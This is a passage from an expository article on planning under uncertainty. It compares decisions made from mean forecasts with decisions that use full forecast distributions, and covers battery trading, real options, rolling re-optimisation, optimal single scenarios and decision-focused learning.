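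Such caution can raise average profit when the mean forecasts contain errors. The operator picks the most promising of 276 pairs of hours, and the forecast often overstates the profit of the pair that looks best. Suppose there are only two pairs, both with a true expected profit of −€2, and each forecast is independently and equally likely to be €5 too high or €5 too low. At least one pair appears profitable on 75% of days, and trading it loses €2 on average. A strict threshold rules out many of these trades. An operator with a point forecast could get a similar benefit by trading only if the predicted profit exceeds, say, €10, but the study did not test this.

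The third row shows that a distribution is not always better than a mean. Its method forecast each hour separately and treated the hours as independent. This overstated the uncertainty of the profit, as the variance formula implies, and the method's 95% ranges contained the actual profit up to 98% of the time. In Germany the method earned less than the point forecast at both cost levels, even with the most favourable threshold.

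Probabilistic forecasts reduced risk in both countries. With the €40 cost, the loss that the battery exceeded on the worst 5% of trading days fell from €21.77 to €13.82 in Germany and from €27.88 to €21.42 in Spain. A cautious operator might value the lower risk more than the extra profit.

A different type of order would change the problem again. Hirsch and Ziel mention the loop bid, available on the EPEX power exchange, which links a purchase to a sale and makes both depend on their combined cash flow. With it, an operator with a €40 cost could in effect limit trading to cases where the price difference turned out to be at least €40. The operator would then not need a forecast to decide whether to trade, but would need more than mean prices to choose the hours. If the prices in one pair of hours always differ by €45, trading them earns €5 after the cost. If the prices in another pair differ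 by €20 or €60 with equal probability, the average difference is only €40, yet trading them earns €10 on average, because the order goes through only when the difference is €60.

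## Decisions that can be delayed or revised

Many decisions can wait for a better forecast or be corrected later, unlike a bid in a day-ahead auction, which is final once the auction closes. Planners often handle these decisions by *rolling re-optimisation* (model predictive control in engineering). They solve the plug-in problem for the coming days or months, carry out only the first step, and solve it again when the forecast changes.

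This uses every new forecast, but it isn't the full-distribution policy, because each time the planner chooses the first step as though no more information would arrive. The planner therefore assigns no extra value to a step for leaving room to react.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million, either now or next year. The plant will earn $160 million or $60 million, with equal probability, and the company will know which by next year. Without discounting, building now has an expected profit of $10 million, because mean earnings are $110 million. If the company waits, it will build only if it learns that the plant will earn $160 million. It then makes a profit of $60 million half the time and nothing otherwise, so waiting has an expected profit of $30 million.

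A planner who works from mean earnings calculates a profit of $10 million whether they build now or next year. If delay costs even a little, that planner builds now, and re-solving the problem next year can't help because the money has already been spent.

Using the whole distribution is not enough by itself. A planner who considers both outcomes but commits today to a construction date also gets $10 million for either date. The other $20 million appears only if next year's decision can depend on next year's news. With two decisions, the problem is

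min over x₁ of E[ min over x₂ of E[ f(x₁, x₂, ξ₁, ξ₂) | ξ₁ ] ],

where the planner chooses x₂ after observing ξ₁. Two-stage recourse is the shortest version of this. The planner needs to know when news will arrive as well as what it might be.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developments that destroy a natural area. If people will later learn more about what the area is worth, keeping it intact has a value beyond its expected benefits. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their means will make irreversible choices too often. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business, treating an opportunity to invest as an option that a company gives up when it invests. Here the plant's expected profit of $10 million is less than the option's value of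 $30 million.

### When irreversibility argues for delay

Waiting is worth $20 million more than building now because it avoids a 50% chance of losing $40 million. The good outcome has no effect on this difference, which Ben Bernanke called the "bad news principle" in 1983. Other changes to the example can remove the advantage or reverse it:

| Change to the example | Build now ($ million) | Wait ($ million) |
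|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 |
| Good outcome is $260 million | 60 | 80 |
| Company can resell the plant for $80 million after bad news | 20 | 30 |
| Company can resell it for $100 million | 30 | 30 |
| Bad outcome is $110 million | 35 | 35 |
| Waiting forfeits $25 million of early income | 35 | 30 |
| A rival will take the site with 80% probability | 10 | 6 |

Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay only if useful news will arrive in the meantime, the news could change the decision, and waiting costs less than the loss it may prevent. With full resale, waiting would prevent no loss, and with a bad outcome of $110 million, the company would build regardless of what it learned.

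Delay can also have irreversible consequences, since a town that postpones a flood wall cannot undo a flood that happens before the wall is built. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, because nobody can recover the full cost of an unneeded power plant and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Knowing that an investment is irreversible therefore does not settle whether investing or waiting keeps the more valuable options open.

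### When re-solving with the mean is exactly right

In one important class of problems, a planner can ignore future learning without any loss. Let s be the state of a system, such as the distance of a water level from its target, and let x be a correction. The next state is

s′ = as + bx + ξ,

where a and b are known and the shock ξ has mean zero and variance σ². Each period costs qs² + rx², with q and r positive. The shocks are independent of one another and of the decisions, and no limit on s or x ever binds. Re-solving the plug-in problem each period then gives the full-distribution policy. This is *linear-quadratic certainty equivalence*, which extends the earlier result on quadratic costs to decisions over time.

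The proof starts from the last correction, which minimises

rx² + qE[(as + bx + ξ)²] = rx² + q(as + bx)² + qσ².

As with a single decision, the shock only adds a constant. The best x is a fixed multiple of s, and substituting it back gives a fixed multiple of s² plus a constant. The planner therefore faces a quadratic cost one period earlier too, and the same step can be repeated back to the present.

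Suppose a, b, q and r all equal 1, two corrections remain, and the cost counts both corrections and the deviation after each. The best policy removes 60% of the deviation now and half of whatever deviation there is next time. Its expected cost is 0.6s² + 2.5σ². Fixing both corrections at the start would raise that to 0.6s² + 3σ². Being able to react therefore saves 0.5σ² whatever the first correction is, so it gives no reason to change that correction. At the plant, by contrast, the news was worth $20 million to a company that had waited and nothing to one that had already built.

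Each assumption matters:

- **Quadratic cost.** A reservoir is at its target level, and tomorrow it will gain or lose one unit of water with equal probability. Releasing x units today costs x² dollars, and each unit above the target tomorrow does $4 of damage. The mean suggests releasing nothing, which costs $2 on average. Releasing one unit costs $1 and prevents any damage.
- **Linear dynamics.** Suppose the next state is (x + ξ)², where ξ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the cost is its squared distance from 4. The plug-in decision, x = 2, leads to 1 or 9 and an expected cost of 17. Choosing x = 1 leads to 0 or 4 and an expected cost of 8.
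- **Additive noise.** If b is uncertain, as in Brainard's model, a larger correction makes the result more variable.
- **No binding limits.** A small grid has 2 MWh in its battery and needs 1 MWh today. Tomorrow it will need nothing or 2 MWh, with equal probability. A generator can supply power today for €100 per MWh, while emergency power tomorrow costs €500. The mean need tomorrow is 1 MWh, so the plug-in plan leaves the generator off, at an expected cost of €250. Generating 1 MWh today costs €100 and avoids the emergency. All the prices are constant, but the battery cannot go below empty.

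### Actions that produce information

So far, the planner has received new information whatever they did, but sometimes a planner has to act to get it. Suppose a retailer is considering a new kind of shop in ten similar towns. Each shop costs $100,000 and is equally likely to earn $150,000 or $30,000, and all ten will turn out the same way. Mean earnings are $90,000, which is less than the cost, so a planner who uses the mean opens none. Re-solving the problem every day doesn't change that decision, because the planner learns nothing new without opening a shop.

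Opening one shop loses $10,000 on average, but half the time the retailer learns from it that the other nine would make $50,000 each, so the expected profit from starting with one shop is $215,000. Here uncertainty is a reason to act sooner, even though the retailer can't recover the cost of the first shop.

Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and helps to reveal how it works. The two purposes can conflict. In Brainard's model, the uncertain effect of policy has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a reason for a weaker policy. Suppose this effect is normally distributed and output is also subject to normal shocks with a standard deviation of 1. After one period, the standard deviation of the effect falls to 0.35 with a policy of 2 units and to 0.12 with a policy of 8 units, but stays at 0.5 with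 a policy of zero. A government that will act again next year therefore has a reason to act more strongly now.

Experimenting has no such benefit in linear-quadratic problems with known a and b. The planner can subtract the exact effect of x, so the choice of x doesn't change how much the planner learns about the shocks. In other problems, an exact solution must track how each possible action would change the forecast distribution. This is rarely practical, so planners more often add a few experiments to an ordinary plan.

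### Why frequent re-planning removes much of the loss

Most systems don't meet the linear-quadratic assumptions, but re-solving with average forecasts often works well anyway. A planner who re-solves commits only to the next step and starts each new plan from what has happened so far, so mistakes are less likely to build up.

*An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Benchmark Practice-based Heuristics* (Lai, Margot and Secomandi, 2008) measured the benefit for natural gas storage. A trader can buy gas, store it and sell it later, making one decision a month for two years. The plug-in plan treats futures prices, the prices agreed today for later delivery, as the prices that will occur. Lai and colleagues simulated 10,000 price paths for each of 12 cases and compared the profits with an upper bound on what any strategy could earn.

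| Method | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Plug-in plan, made once | 40–87% |
| Simplified stochastic policy, calculated once | 80–97% |
| Plug-in plan, re-solved monthly | 92–99.6% |
| Simplified stochastic policy, re-solved monthly | 95–99.7% |

In all 12 cases, the re-solved plug-in plan earned more than the stochastic policy calculated once, even though that policy also responded to current prices. Adding a stochastic model to monthly re-solving gained at most about 2.5 percentage points. But *Seasonal energy storage operations with limited flexibility* finds that re-solving can fall well short of the optimum when stores fill and empty slowly. It proposes adjusting some prices before each solution to reflect the value of keeping options open.

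*Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) explains the good results mathematically. For smooth problems without constraints, the paper proves that the difference between the re-solved plug-in decision and the best one shrinks in proportion to σ². Near an optimum, the loss from a small mistake grows with the square of its size, so the loss shrinks in proportion to σ⁴, and halving the uncertainty cuts it to about a sixteenth.

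The theorem applies only when σ is small enough, and it gives no threshold. Messerer and colleagues tested it on a system with a steep penalty for falling below a limit. The loss followed the σ⁴ rule for small σ, but for some starting points the rule no longer held once σ reached about 0.1 and shocks could push the system towards the limit. They conclude that stochastic planning can do much better than re-solving only when disturbances are large or constraints matter.

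### Storage, where the limits bind

Batteries and reservoirs constantly reach their limits, which makes them a hard test for re-planning. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control based on Mixed Random Variables* (2026) compares controllers for home batteries in 15 buildings. Given the same imperfect forecasts, the stochastic controller's costs were 6.8% higher than those of a controller with perfect forecasts, and its deterministic counterpart's were 12.4% higher. The deterministic controller sometimes emptied the battery and then had to buy power from the grid, much like the small grid described above.

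The choice of which planned schedule to follow, which doesn't involve probabilities, had a larger effect. Both of these controllers keep to the planned exchange with the grid and let the battery absorb forecast errors. A deterministic controller that instead kept to the planned battery schedule had costs about 31% above the ideal.

Sacilotto, Bernardelli and Gualandi (2026), in *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems*, also found that quick reactions could replace much of the stochastic planning. They compared controllers with a simple rule that stores surplus solar power and uses it when the home needs it. In six cases, a controller that re-solved a problem with 100 scenarios every 15 minutes closed 47–73% of the cost gap between this rule and perfect foresight. Another controller, which needed less computation, closed 34–68%. It made a plan from the average forecast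 every hour, then let the simple rule respond to actual demand within bounds set by the plan. When the aim was to cut emissions, measured by the grid's average carbon intensity, the simple rule was already close to the best possible, and the forecast-based controllers did worse than it in seven of eight cases.

The stakes are higher for a whole power system. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (Göke, 2026) simulates 80 years on a model loosely based on Switzerland, Germany and France, with 90% of power from wind and sun. It compares two operators who know the next two days exactly, plan up to about two weeks ahead, and re-plan every two days. The deterministic operator uses a single forecast, and the stochastic operator uses a branching set of scenarios. The table shows how much more gas-fired generation each needed than an operator with perfect foresight.

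| Time until a forecast loses nearly all its value | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| 20 days | 5.7% | 2.1% |

The stochastic operator never ran short of power. In the main case, where forecasts lose their value after 15 days, the deterministic operator failed to supply 0.08% of demand, several times the usual industry limit of 0.01–0.02%. With only 70% wind and solar power, the two operators' gas use differed only marginally.

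These figures probably overstate the harm from planning with the mean, because the deterministic operator didn't have the mean. Göke creates each forecast by adding an error to the weather that will actually occur. The deterministic operator gets one of these forecasts at random, while the stochastic operator's scenarios come from the whole set, in which many errors should cancel out. Part of the stochastic operator's advantage may therefore come from a better central forecast. Giving the deterministic operator the average of the same scenarios would have separated that part from the benefit of planning for uncertainty.

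### Trading while forecasts change

After the day-ahead auction, European traders can keep buying and selling power for each hour until shortly before delivery. *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages* (Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues, 2025) tests a strategy that makes the most profitable trades for a battery at current prices and revises them when prices change. On German data for 2021, recalculating the trades after every relevant change in the offers earned 58% more than recalculating them once an hour and 14% more than once a minute. Some of that gain comes from catching offers that soon disappear.

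This strategy never waits for a better price, however fast it re-solves. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) gives an example with a 1 MWh battery. The strategy buys power for an early hour at €27 and sells power for the last hour at €63, which locks in €36. Later, the selling price for another hour rises to €66. Switching to that hour would mean buying back the first sale, also for €66, so it would add no profit. (The paper gives a profit of €37, but it uses an outdated price of €65 for the purchase.) A trader with a good forecast would have bought at €27, waited to sell at €66, and earned €39.

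One battery-trading method forecasts the distribution of prices over the rest of the trading session and places orders at favourable quantiles of that distribution, while still accepting current offers that look better. In simulations for 2023 and 2024, this raised profits by 1–27% for batteries that take two hours to discharge and by 13–42% for four-hour batteries. One-hour batteries earned less than they did without forecasts. Waiting leaves a trader with half-finished deals that may be expensive to complete, and a longer-lasting battery spreads this risk over several hours. The simulations did not include the effect of the battery's own trades on prices.

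A forecast's uncertainty can also change while its mean stays the same. *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts* (Tankov and Tinsi, 2021) studies a wind farm that sells its output in advance for delivery at noon. It can trade at noon the day before and then every six hours as new forecasts arrive. At delivery, it settles any difference between its sales and its output at the final market price, plus a penalty of €10 per MWh. The farm is risk-averse, so its best position may change when the forecast becomes less certain.

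Tankov and Tinsi model the mean and variance of the wind forecast as both changing randomly until delivery. They fitted the model to weather forecasts from January 2015, used simulation to find the best trading strategy, and tested it on a million new simulated paths. It earned 5% more revenue than a strategy that they describe as using only point forecasts.

However, the rival strategy also re-optimised at every update and, unlike a plug-in planner, allowed for uncertainty in the wind. It assumed that this uncertainty followed a fixed pattern, so the 5% measures the benefit of tracking changes in uncertainty. The test data came from the winning strategy's own model.

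The gain was clear only when market prices tended to rise or fall over the trading period; without a trend, the two strategies' profits were too close to separate. This makes sense because the penalty is the same for a surplus and a shortfall, so the farm should aim near the middle of the forecast however wide it is. With a trend, the simulated farm could also speculate by taking positions of up to five times its maximum output. Tankov and Tinsi cite evidence that real intraday prices trend by about €0.04 per MWh each hour, or roughly €1 over the 24 hours, on a starting price of €40.

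## When one well-chosen number can replace the distribution

Even when the mean forecast leads to the wrong decision, another single forecast may lead to the right one. The depot with $500 morning vans needs two vans on average but should book three, and a planner given a forecast of three will book three. The newsvendor quantile works the same way for a single product. The planner still treats the forecast as certain, but the forecaster chooses the number based on the decision it will lead to.

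Write x(v) for the decision that is best if ξ is certain to equal v, so that x(μ) is the plug-in decision. Then

min over x of E[f(x, ξ)] ≤ min over v of E[f(x(v), ξ)] ≤ E[f(x(μ), ξ)].

These are the expected costs of using the full distribution, the best single value and the mean. The first inequality holds because every x(v) is a permitted decision, so a planner limited to these decisions cannot do better than one who can choose any permitted decision. The second holds because the mean is one of the values the forecaster could report. At the depot the three costs are $300, $300 and $325. Schutte and colleagues use this ordering to split the loss from planning with the mean into the part a planner could avoid by using the best single value and the part that would remain.

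Cristian and colleagues give a short proof that one number is enough whenever matching the decision to the unknown quantity minimizes the cost. A planner given the number v then chooses x(v) = v, so the forecaster can report the decision that is best under the full distribution, and the planner will choose it. For the penalty (x − ξ)⁴ in the earlier example, the right number to report is 1.64, although the mean is 1.

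The right number doesn't have to be a possible outcome. The factory with overtime should make 110 units, so its forecaster should report a demand of 110, even though demand can only be 70, 100 or 130. Dakota's forecaster should report 50 desks and 110 tables, a combination that never occurs. In these problems the forecast is just the best decision reported as a demand, so the proof doesn't help us find it.

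### Optimal scenarios for problems with recourse

In larger problems the decision and the unknown quantity are different kinds of thing. A company may choose which warehouses to build, for example, before it learns what each town will order. Homem-de-Mello, Valencia and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Outside the Box*, prove that one scenario can still be enough in many of these problems. The planner minimises

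g(x) + E[Q(x, ξ)],

where g(x) is the cost of the advance plan and Q(x, ξ) is the recourse cost, the lowest value of q·y for which

Wy = ξ − Tx and y ≥ 0.

Here ξ lists the requirements, and Tx is how much of each one the plan covers. The corrective actions are y, their prices are q, and the table W shows how much each action contributes to each requirement.

The theorem requires the prices q and the table W to be known in advance. The permitted plans must form a convex set, which rules out decisions limited to whole numbers, and g must be convex. The corrective actions must be able to close any gap at a finite cost, without offering unlimited profits. The distribution of ξ can have any shape. If x* is a full-distribution decision, then x* is also a best decision for the single scenario

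ξ* = Tx*.

In other words, the forecaster should report requirements that the best plan meets exactly.

The newsvendor with a shortage cost of $4 and a surplus cost of $1 shows why this works. The best order is about 125. At that point, one more unit has a 20% chance of saving $4 and an 80% chance of wasting $1, so the average cost stays the same. If the seller instead assumes that demand will be exactly 125, the best order is still 125, because each additional unit reduces the cost by $4 up to that point and increases it by $1 beyond it.

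With many requirements, the recourse cost is again the highest of several flat surfaces, whose slopes do not depend on ξ. In each scenario, its slope at x* is the slope of one of these surfaces, or a weighted average of several slopes where surfaces meet. The slope of the expected recourse cost at x* is therefore also a weighted average of the surfaces' slopes, and it balances the slope of the advance cost. In the scenario ξ* = Tx*, there is no gap to close at x*, so all the surfaces meet there at a cost of zero. At this kink, every weighted average of their slopes is a supporting slope of the recourse cost. These include the average that balances the advance cost in the full problem, so x* is optimal for the single scenario too.

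Homem-de-Mello and colleagues note that most published two-stage test problems have fixed prices and a fixed table W. The main exceptions have uncertain prices or returns, as in portfolio choice. They also acknowledge that the optimal scenario does not reflect any relationship between the unknown quantities. For instance, Dakota's demands for desks and tables rise and fall together, but its optimal scenario combines low demand for desks with medium demand for tables.

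The formula ξ* = Tx* contains the best plan, so a forecaster who uses it must first solve the original problem, which can be very hard. According to *On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage* (2026), linear problems of this kind are #P-hard even if the second stage has only one constraint and two variables. They are therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Given an explicit list of scenarios, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, but the list may be enormous.

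The theorem is more useful to someone who makes the same type of decision every day. It guarantees that a suitable number exists for each day, so a forecaster can train a model to approximate it from past data. The training may take a long time, but the planner then solves only a one-scenario problem each day. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues tested this approach on synthetic data and on real data from a bike-sharing scheme, and found that it did well against established methods.

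### Wallace's objection

Stein Wallace, co-author of the Dakota example, argued in 2000 that planning for one scenario can be hopeless whichever scenario the planner picks. As Homem-de-Mello and colleagues describe it, he supported this with very simple problems in which no single scenario leads to the same decision as the full distribution. They reply that their theorem doesn't cover these problems. The theorem requires the recourse cost, which is the cost of repairing a plan, to be finite. One of Wallace's problems fits the same equations only if that cost is either zero or infinite, because a plan that fails can't be repaired.

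Suppose the feed mill must have 100 kg of protein whether the year is wet or dry, and the two are equally likely. A sack costs $20 from the first supplier and $21 from the second. In a wet year, the first supplier's sacks each contain 5 kg of protein and the second's contain 15 kg. In a dry year, these amounts are reversed. Five sacks from each supplier provide exactly 100 kg in either year and cost $205. But a mill that assumes any one pair of contents will buy only from the supplier whose protein is cheaper under that assumption. The cheapest way to guarantee 100 kg from one supplier is to buy 20 sacks at $20 each, which costs $400.

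The one exception is a tie between plans. If the forecaster reports about 9.76 kg and 10.24 kg, protein costs the same from both suppliers, so every mix that provides 100 kg looks equally good. Five sacks from each is one such mix, but an optimisation program could return any of them. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that x* is one of the best plans for the scenario ξ*. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues suggest adding a small term to the cost to break such ties.

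Even if the mill can buy missing protein later for $10 per kilogram, no single forecast leads it to the best order. The full distribution does, and that order is still the $205 plan of five sacks from each supplier. A mill that uses the mean content of 10 kg per sack buys ten sacks from the first supplier for $200. In wet years it is then 50 kg short and pays another $500, so its expected cost is $450. The best single forecast leads to the $400 plan.

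This example contradicts the theorem as Homem-de-Mello and colleagues state it, because they also allow the effect of the plan, T, to be uncertain and use its mean in the optimal scenario. Their proof averages T separately from the value of extra supplies, but at the mill the two are related, since protein is most valuable when the sacks contain little of it. The theorem holds if T is known and only the requirements are uncertain. *Application-Driven Optimal Pointwise Forecasts for a Class of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs*, a later conference abstract by Homem-de-Mello, Lagos and colleagues (2025), states the result this way.

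### Decisions that no single forecast can reach

Schutte and colleagues ask more generally which decisions a single forecast can produce. If every permitted decision is the best one for some value of ξ, then for any distribution, some single forecast leads to the same decision as the full distribution. This condition is stronger than necessary, because a planner only needs a forecast that leads to that one decision.

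Schutte and colleagues call a decision *dominated* if, for every value of ξ, some other decision is strictly better. The better alternative can be different for each value. No single forecast would lead to a dominated decision. They prove that a single forecast is insufficient exactly when the best decision under the full distribution is dominated. A dominated decision can still be the best under uncertainty, because each alternative may be slightly better in some outcomes and much worse in others.

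For continuous decisions, they identify one common reason why planning for a single value of ξ can't lead to the best decision. For each value, the cost may keep falling as the decision moves towards an edge of the permitted range, while the expected cost is lowest somewhere in the middle. This is why the Kelly investor can't reach the best mix of shares and savings by planning for a single value.

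Their other example involves buying sets of items. Set A covers item 1 and costs $4, set B covers item 2 and costs $4, and set C covers both and costs $7. The buyer will need either both items or neither, with equal probability. After learning which, the buyer can get a missing item for $7 or return an unneeded A or B for a $3 refund, but can't return C.

| Purchase | Cost if both items are needed | Cost if neither is needed | Expected cost |
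|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $8 | $2 | $5 |
| A only | $11 | $1 | $6 |
| C | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Nothing | $14 | $0 | $7 |

Buying A and B is best, but no buyer who is certain of the requirements would do it. A buyer certain of needing both items would buy C, which is a dollar cheaper. A buyer certain of needing only item 1 would buy A alone for $4, because buying both and returning B costs $5. A buyer certain of needing nothing would buy nothing. The most useful single forecast is that the buyer will need just one item. The buyer never needs just one, but acting on this forecast gives an expected cost of $6. The mean forecast is half of each item, and rounding it up or down gives an expected cost of $7.

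The theorem does not apply here, even though all the prices are known and only the requirements are uncertain. Letting the buyer purchase fractions of a set would not change this, because anyone certain of the requirements would still use C for the part that both items share and would never buy both A and B.

The formula ξ* = Tx* replaces every requirement in ξ, but some of them are fixed. In the equations for this problem, the rule that a buyer can return only what they bought is a requirement with a known value of zero. A forecaster who predicts only how many items the buyer will need cannot change that rule.

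The factory with overtime also has a fixed requirement. Its best plan is to make 110 units, and the formula gives a scenario in which demand is 110 and overtime capacity is zero, although the known capacity is 20. The false capacity is unnecessary here, because a demand forecast of 110 is enough by itself. So when a requirement is partly fixed, a single forecast is no longer guaranteed to work, but it may still work.

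### Training a model to find the number

*Decision-focused learning* is a way to look for the best single value without first solving the full problem. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, survey the field, which combines a forecasting model and an optimisation program in one training process. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues trace the idea back to work by Yoshua Bengio in 1997. For each past day, the training goes through four steps:

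1. The model makes a forecast from the information available on that day.
2. The optimisation program finds the best decision for that forecast.
3. The outcome that actually occurred determines what the decision would have cost.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to lower this cost.

Researchers usually evaluate a decision by its regret, which here means its cost minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. The cost of that best decision does not depend on the model, so minimising average regret is the same as minimising average cost.

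Ordinary training minimises the squared error of the forecast, which at the depot would give a forecast of two vans. Training to minimise cost would give a higher number, because booking three vans is cheaper on average. The model never has to estimate the probabilities of needing one, two or three vans, since the past outcomes already reflect them. The resulting forecasts may be less accurate than the mean, but as Liu (2026) observes in *Decision-Focused Learning*, better predictions do not in general produce better decisions.

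The usual training algorithms rely on how the cost changes when the forecast changes slightly, and often it doesn't change at all. If the depot's planner accepts fractional forecasts, any forecast between 1.2 and 2.2 leads to two vans, and any forecast between 2.2 and 3.2 leads to three. Raising a forecast from 2.0 to 2.01 doesn't change the cost, so it gives the algorithm no basis for adjusting the model.

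One remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts during training. Suppose the algorithm draws forecasts v from a normal distribution with a mean of m = 2.0 and a standard deviation of s = 0.5. About a third of the draws lead to three vans, which cost $300. Most of the others lead to two vans and cost $325 on average, and a few low draws lead to one van and cost $600. The higher draws tend to be cheaper, so the algorithm raises m. Formally, it uses the fact that the slope of the expected cost with respect to m is the average of

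cost × (v − m)/s².

The calculation needs only the cost of each decision, so the optimisation program can be of any kind. In *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning*, Silvestri, Berden and colleagues (2026) show that this method also works when the constraints are uncertain, and that it matches or beats more specialised methods where those apply. In *Learning From Scenarios for Repairable Stochastic Scheduling*, Van den Houten, Tax and colleagues (2023) adapt similar techniques to scheduling problems in which job durations are uncertain and the planner may have to repair the original schedule.

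Training cannot make a single forecast produce a dominated decision, so Schutte and colleagues suggest two replacements. In one, the model outputs several scenarios, and the program minimises the average cost over them. The scenarios do not have to represent the true distribution well. For example, a Kelly investor who considers only two equally likely scenarios for shares, a 50% loss and a 130% gain, will keep about 46.5% in the bank. This is the same mix that the full distribution gives, and no single forecast can produce it.

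*Contextual Scenario Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Programming* (2025) likewise looks for a few scenarios that lead to a good decision. It warns that several solutions can be equally good for a small set of scenarios but may perform very differently under the true distribution.

Schutte and colleagues also suggest a *quadratic substitute*, which does not forecast ξ. The model outputs a proposed decision v, and the program selects the permitted decision x closest to it by minimising the squared distance ‖x − v‖². Every permitted decision is reachable, because the model can propose it directly. The real costs matter only during training. Although v takes the place of a forecast, the model has in effect learned to make the decision.

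### Three experiments

Schutte and colleagues compared these methods on three problems they chose or modified so that a single forecast would not be enough. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random choices and used neural networks of the same size for every method.

- **Portfolio.** The investor divides money between a bank deposit and ten randomly chosen securities, and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The 2,898 data points come from real markets.
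- **Covering.** The buyer chooses among 25 sets to cover five items. Missing items are expensive, and the buyer can return single-item sets for 80% of their cost. The data are simulated.
- **Routing.** A driver plans a route before knowing which of ten customers will need a visit. Missing one who does costs five times a direct return trip. The driver can also reserve direct trips and cancel them free of charge. A direct trip never pays if the driver knows who needs a visit, but it is useful protection when the driver does not. These data are simulated too.

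The table shows average regret on data not used to train the models. The benchmark is a decision made with perfect knowledge of the outcome, so even an ideal forecaster would have some regret.

| Method | Portfolio (%) | Covering | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 1.75 | 579.2 | 143.2 |
| Mean forecast plus 16 past errors | 1.92 | 338.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained single value | 2.96 | 278.5 | 55.5 |
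| Two trained scenarios | 2.35 | 188.0 | 34.3 |
| Eight trained scenarios | 2.24 | not tested | 12.8 |
| Sixteen trained scenarios | 2.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Quadratic substitute | 1.70 | 202.7 | 23.9 |

In covering and routing, the results follow the theoretical ordering. Training the single value cut regret by 52% and 61% compared with the mean, and using two scenarios cut it by about another third. In routing, eight scenarios did much better still. An earlier version of the paper suggests this is because two equally likely scenarios can only represent a 0%, 50% or 100% chance that a customer needs a visit.

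Part of the gain does not require decision-focused learning. The method in the second row adds past forecast errors to an ordinary mean forecast to give the program 16 scenarios. In routing, it had less regret than the trained single value, and in covering, it removed most of the difference in regret between the mean and that value. It was also much faster to train. For the covering problem, ordinary training took 41 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for the trained single value and more than ten for two scenarios.

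In the portfolio problem, the trained single value did much worse than the mean. This is consistent with the theoretical ordering, which applies to the best single value, because training may fail to find that value. Here almost any forecast puts all the money into one investment, and a small change in the forecast leaves it there. Schutte and colleagues report that the model therefore received no signal about which way to adjust its forecast and could not learn at all. They did not use the noise method for this problem.

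The portfolio model learned better with more scenarios, but even with 16 it did worse than the mean forecast. Only the quadratic substitute did better than the mean, and its advantage of 0.05 percentage points was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.4 for both methods. Schutte and colleagues' significance tests compare their new methods with the trained single value, which was the weakest method in this experiment. The study's only real data therefore provide little evidence that any of the more elaborate methods improved on the mean, although in theory no single forecast can produce the best portfolio.

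### The price of a biased forecast

A number chosen for one decision can be badly wrong for another. In the earlier example, the seller's demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. With a shortage cost of $4 and a surplus cost of $1, the best single forecast is about 125. The table shows what happens if the costs change but the seller still orders 125.

| Shortage cost | Surplus cost | Expected cost of ordering 125 | Expected cost of ordering the mean | Lowest expected cost |
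|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | $42.0 | $59.8 | $42.0 |
| $9 | $1 | $58.7 | $119.7 | $52.6 |
| $1 | $1 | $31.9 | $23.9 | $23.9 |
| $1 | $4 | $117.7 | $59.8 | $42.0 |

The biased forecast is still better than the mean if shortages become more expensive, but if the two costs swap, ordering the forecast amount costs almost twice as much as ordering the mean. The seller cannot correct the forecast without more information, because many distributions share the same 80% quantile. For example, normal demand with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 18 would also give a forecast of 125, but after the swap the best order would be 95, compared with 75 for the original seller.

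Other people in the same company may need a different number even if no costs change. Suppose a colleague is considering the earlier machine, which costs $110 and earns $1 for each unit of demand. The colleague needs the mean of 100 and should not buy the machine, because it would lose $10 on average. If they mistook the 125 for the mean, they would buy it. Similarly, a planner who adds the usual reserve to a forecast that was already raised will allow for the same risk twice.

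A biased forecast is also harder to check. Demand should fall below the seller's forecast on 80% of days, so a forecaster can count how often it does. There is no similarly simple test for an optimal scenario in a large recourse problem. There may be several optimal scenarios, some of which could never occur, so the forecaster learns little about whether the model is working by comparing them with what happened. The forecaster has to evaluate the decisions instead, which requires the whole optimisation problem and its costs.

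If costs change often, a forecaster can give the model the current costs as an input, provided that the training data cover a wide enough range of them. Otherwise the model needs retraining. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work in the field assumes a fixed dataset and objective, and studies how to keep updating a model when both change over time.

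## When the forecast distribution is itself wrong

In most of the examples so far, the planner had the correct distribution. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate it from limited data, using a model that may not fit, and a decision based on a bad estimate can turn out worse than the plug-in decision.

### How large the error has to be

Take the seller whose demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and who loses $4 for each missing unit and $1 for each surplus one. If the seller knows the mean but wrongly believes the standard deviation is s, the order is 100 + 0.84s.

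| Standard deviation the seller believes | Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (orders the mean) | 100.0 | $59.8 |
| 15 | 112.6 | $46.1 |
| 30 (correct) | 125.2 | $42.0 |
| 60 | 150.5 | $53.4 |
| 69 | 158.4 | $59.8 |
| 90 | 175.7 | $76.0 |

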